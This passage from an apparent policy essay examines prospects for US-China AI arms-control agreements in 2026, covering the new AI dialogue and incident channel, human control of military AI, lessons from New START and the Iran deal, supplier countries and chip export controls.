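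Moscow might accept limits in exchange for something else, most likely sanctions relief or recognition as an equal. It has linked arms control to other disputes before. When Putin suspended New START in February 2023, he cited Western support for Ukraine and demanded that any future count include French and British warheads.

Moscow has had to promise little so far. At a summit in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, Trump, Xi and Putin signed a declaration on nuclear risks, reform of the United Nations, energy supplies and international courts. It did not cover AI and set no date for talks on nuclear risks. Putin acknowledged afterwards that the goals weren't ambitious and that nobody would be forced to comply, The Korea Times reported. Russia has, however, joined the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China launched in Shanghai in July and which soon had 37 members, according to The Standard's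 *Handshakes and the ‘Silicon Curtain’*.

### The talks of 2026

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May to start a new round of talks on AI safety. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes former officials who wanted the talks partly so that Washington could learn where China was advancing and where it was vulnerable.

The United States and China held the first round of their AI dialogue in September as part of their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the talks, and Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. During Xi's visit to Washington a few days later, the governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents.

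The US and China described their agreement on a dialogue and incident channel differently. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reports the White House's claim that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The Chinese government's version, printed in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), uses "AI" throughout. Neither government defined an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that it was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other.

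Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents, and then a common threshold for passing the reports on. An AI agent breaking into computers in the other country would be a likely trigger. Such rules would help with a later agreement on limits by getting both governments used to collecting information from their laboratories and sharing some of it.

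On November 10, Bessent said that, as a next step, he wanted the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also warned against illusions about the countries' differences.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the meeting contains this agreement. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* reports that the Chinese foreign ministry mentioned only preventing security risks and keeping AI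 under human control. It adds that Washington has not explained whether a commander would have to approve every strike or only the operation as a whole.

| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| September: name of the dialogue | U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| September: next round | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| November: military AI | Humans always involved in military decisions; no autonomy in major military actions | AI to remain under human control; no specific limits on military systems |

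The understanding on military AI is broader than the one Xi reached with President Biden in November 2024, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons. It is also vaguer, and neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* observes.

The next round of the AI dialogue was due on November 27, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report in Taiwan's United Daily News. Neither government appears to have published a result by early December. In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, an opinion article written for the Chinese magazine Caixin shortly before that date, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2026) suggested a more demanding subject for the dialogue, namely what developers must do before they release a system.

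Military contacts have also grown, but slowly. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reported on December 3 that the US and Chinese militaries were still working on a memorandum to prevent accidents, partly because American officials disagreed. Trump and Xi plan to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

So far the two governments have agreed to talk and to warn each other, but not to cap training runs or admit inspectors. McGuire thinks September's modest results may already be close to the most that their relations allow.

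Even the talks could stop suddenly. In July 2024, China broke off arms control and nonproliferation talks because of American weapons sales to Taiwan. The AI dialogue depends on the trade consultations, and the current trade truce runs only until January 10. Moving the dialogue to a separate body of technical and security officials would protect it better.

### American reluctance to slow down

In 2026, the American government did not want limits either, although much of the debate assumes that Washington wants them and Beijing is the obstacle. VOA reports that Trump has rejected "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, said that the dialogue with China must not drift toward global governance. The United States has also asked the G20 not to govern AI.

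Trump's remarks closely match the beliefs that favor racing. On November 20, he said that the United States was leading and that "whoever wins SI wins", according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*. He therefore expects a decisive victory and thinks the United States will probably win. In the same week, he said that he and Xi both wanted moderate safety rules, provided that the rules did not destroy trillions of dollars of value. Bessent similarly considers human control of military AI compatible with the race, but says the United States must stay ahead.

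Some of the people building the technology disagree. Amodei and the company employees who signed July's letter have called for ways to slow down. On November 22, Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that it was hard to imagine humans keeping control of a vastly smarter superintelligence. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, responded by calling for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence.

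These calls show that fear of losing control has spread well beyond campaigners, and in the model this fear turns a race into a stag hunt. But the calls have not changed American policy, and laboratories that ask for a coordinated slowdown mostly keep training while they wait for one. Chinese officials also have reason to wait, because Beijing would gain little by making concessions for a restraint that Washington has ruled out.

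A future president who wanted limits would still need 67 votes in the Senate to ratify a treaty. Without those votes, the president could make an agreement alone, but a successor could cancel it just as easily.

### Why New START and the Iran deal ended

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. It took effect in 2011, remained in force after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, and allowed up to 18 inspections a year. Inspectors made more than 300 visits before the pandemic interrupted them. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 but said it would still keep to the numerical limits. The parties had already used the one extension the treaty allowed, of up to five years, and it expired in February 2026 without a successor.

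China helped make a successor treaty harder to negotiate, although it was never a party to the original. Ozimek (2026), in *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks*, explains that China is projected to have 1,000 warheads by the end of the decade and that American officials want to include it in any replacement. The United States became less willing to accept limits with one rival while another was building up its arsenal. An AI agreement would face the same difficulty if a country outside it expanded its AI capabilities quickly. A fixed expiry date is also more dangerous for AI than for missiles, since a party could stockpile chips beforehand and begin a large training run the morning after the agreement ended.

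The Iran deal broke down much faster. In July 2015, Iran agreed with six powers to limit its uranium enrichment in return for sanctions relief. It shipped about 11 tons of low-enriched uranium to Russia and removed roughly two thirds of its installed centrifuges. International inspectors repeatedly confirmed that it was complying. Trump withdrew in May 2018 anyway, and Iran began to exceed the limits a year later. Obama had never submitted the deal to the Senate as a treaty, because he did not have the votes.

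Any Chinese negotiator will remember that a country can comply with an agreement, under inspection, and still lose the benefits when a new US president takes office. Trump has about two years left in office, so a deal made in 2027 would soon depend on his successor.

Iran's experience also shows why some concessions would be riskier for China than others. Washington could restore its sanctions with a signature, while Iran could not quickly get its uranium back. China would face a similar problem if it scrapped chips and the United States then withdrew. Stopping a training run would be safer because China could easily restart it, but the other side could rely on it less for the same reason. The parties could begin with reversible limits and move to permanent ones after several years of compliance. They could also exchange benefits in stages so that neither gives up everything first.

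### Countries that hold the inputs

An agreement between Washington and Beijing would depend on the same supplier countries as the export controls, because inspectors would need those countries' production and sales records to track new chips.

Taiwan is the hardest case because Beijing considers it part of China and would object to its signing an agreement as a state. Taiwan lost its United Nations seat in 1971, but the IAEA still inspects its reactors under an arrangement that also involves the United States. A similar arrangement could cover chip factories without settling Taiwan's status. Taipei would still worry that a deal would include concessions to Beijing over Taiwan. In Shenzhen, Xi again pressed Trump over American policy on the island, according to Head Topics.

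The other suppliers earn a good deal from China and do not want Washington to decide for them. While visiting Beijing, the Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, opposed an American bill to tighten controls on chip-making tools and said export controls were for the Netherlands to decide, according to Elbalad News, an Egyptian outlet. He also signed a statement with China supporting international rules on military AI. South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix run large memory factories in China, which gives Beijing leverage over them.

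Many governments are avoiding a choice between the United States and China on AI. The Standard counts 26 countries in Pax Silica, the American-led partnership on AI supply chains, and Kazakhstan belongs to both Pax Silica and China's new organization. Australia agreed to a dialogue with Beijing on AI safety days after signing Pax Silica's latest declaration. The partnership is not binding, and its members rely on China, the world's leading refiner of 19 of 20 strategic minerals.

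The Gulf states have electricity, capital and a growing number of American chips. A campus planned in Abu Dhabi in 2025 would eventually draw 5 gigawatts. At the earlier estimate of roughly one kilowatt per H100-equivalent, that could power about five million H100-equivalents, around twice China's present total. If the campus is ever completed, the Emirates could not be a minor party to any agreement.

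An agreement backed by supplier countries could last longer than one that depends only on the United States and China. If the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea promised to stop supplying tools, parts and memory to whichever party broke the limits, Beijing would not have to rely entirely on American goodwill, and Washington would find it harder to withdraw. But companies in all three countries would lose money if their governments kept this promise, and the three countries depend on the United States in other ways, so China might doubt that they would cut it off.

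### Chip controls in a negotiation

Export controls could be useful in bargaining because China wants them lifted. They also lower China's chances of winning an AI race, which makes a mutual halt more attractive. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, says in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* that China needs to stop the spiral of additional controls. The article describes Xi's unusual hospitality to Trump as an attempt to do so.

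But the chip controls also persuade Beijing that American talk of safety is a cover for keeping China down. The rule on rented chips took effect on the day the two presidents met to discuss cooperation. It is hard for American officials to convince Beijing that a limit on training protects everybody when they also describe their chip policy as a way to stay ahead.

China may also be growing less willing to make concessions in return for relief. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Bessent on the "paucity of orders" from China for the H200, the best chip it is allowed to buy, which he attributes to China's effort to build its own chips. According to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, Trump has suggested that China might get Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced.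 Beijing has less reason to make concessions for chips it expects to receive anyway.

Offering China chips in exchange for restraint would give it more of what the agreement is supposed to limit. Washington could reduce this problem by delivering chips only to declared and monitored data centers, or by offering lower tariffs instead. The bills now before Congress would take away part of the president's authority to make such a trade, leaving the president with less to offer.

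The United States could offer to relax its chip controls in return for a limit on Chinese AI training, but no American official has publicly done so. Until one does, the controls are mainly an obstacle to agreement, even if they keep chips out of China.

### An agreement without Russia

Governments have made arms control agreements that some important countries did not join. In August 1963, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere. China refused to join and tested its first bomb in the atmosphere 14 months later, and France continued atmospheric tests until 1974. The treaty held because neither country came close to threatening the superpowers' lead. By contrast, the United States left the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019, citing Russian violations, but officials also complained that China was free to build the same missiles in large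 numbers.

Russia's position in AI resembles China's position in nuclear weapons in 1963. China now has about 15 percent as many nuclear warheads as Russia, and that was enough to complicate a successor to New START. Russia has perhaps 1 percent as much AI compute as China, so if the United States and China kept chips and new model weights from reaching it, Russia would take much longer than China did to become a comparable obstacle.

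Including Russia from the start would probably be worse than leaving it out. Moscow could demand a veto, as it has in the talks on autonomous weapons, or hold up the agreement to win concessions on Ukraine. Washington and Beijing could agree first and leave the treaty open for others to join. Because China has not used its leverage over Russia during the war, the United States would be wise to get a specific written commitment from China on chips and model weights before signing.
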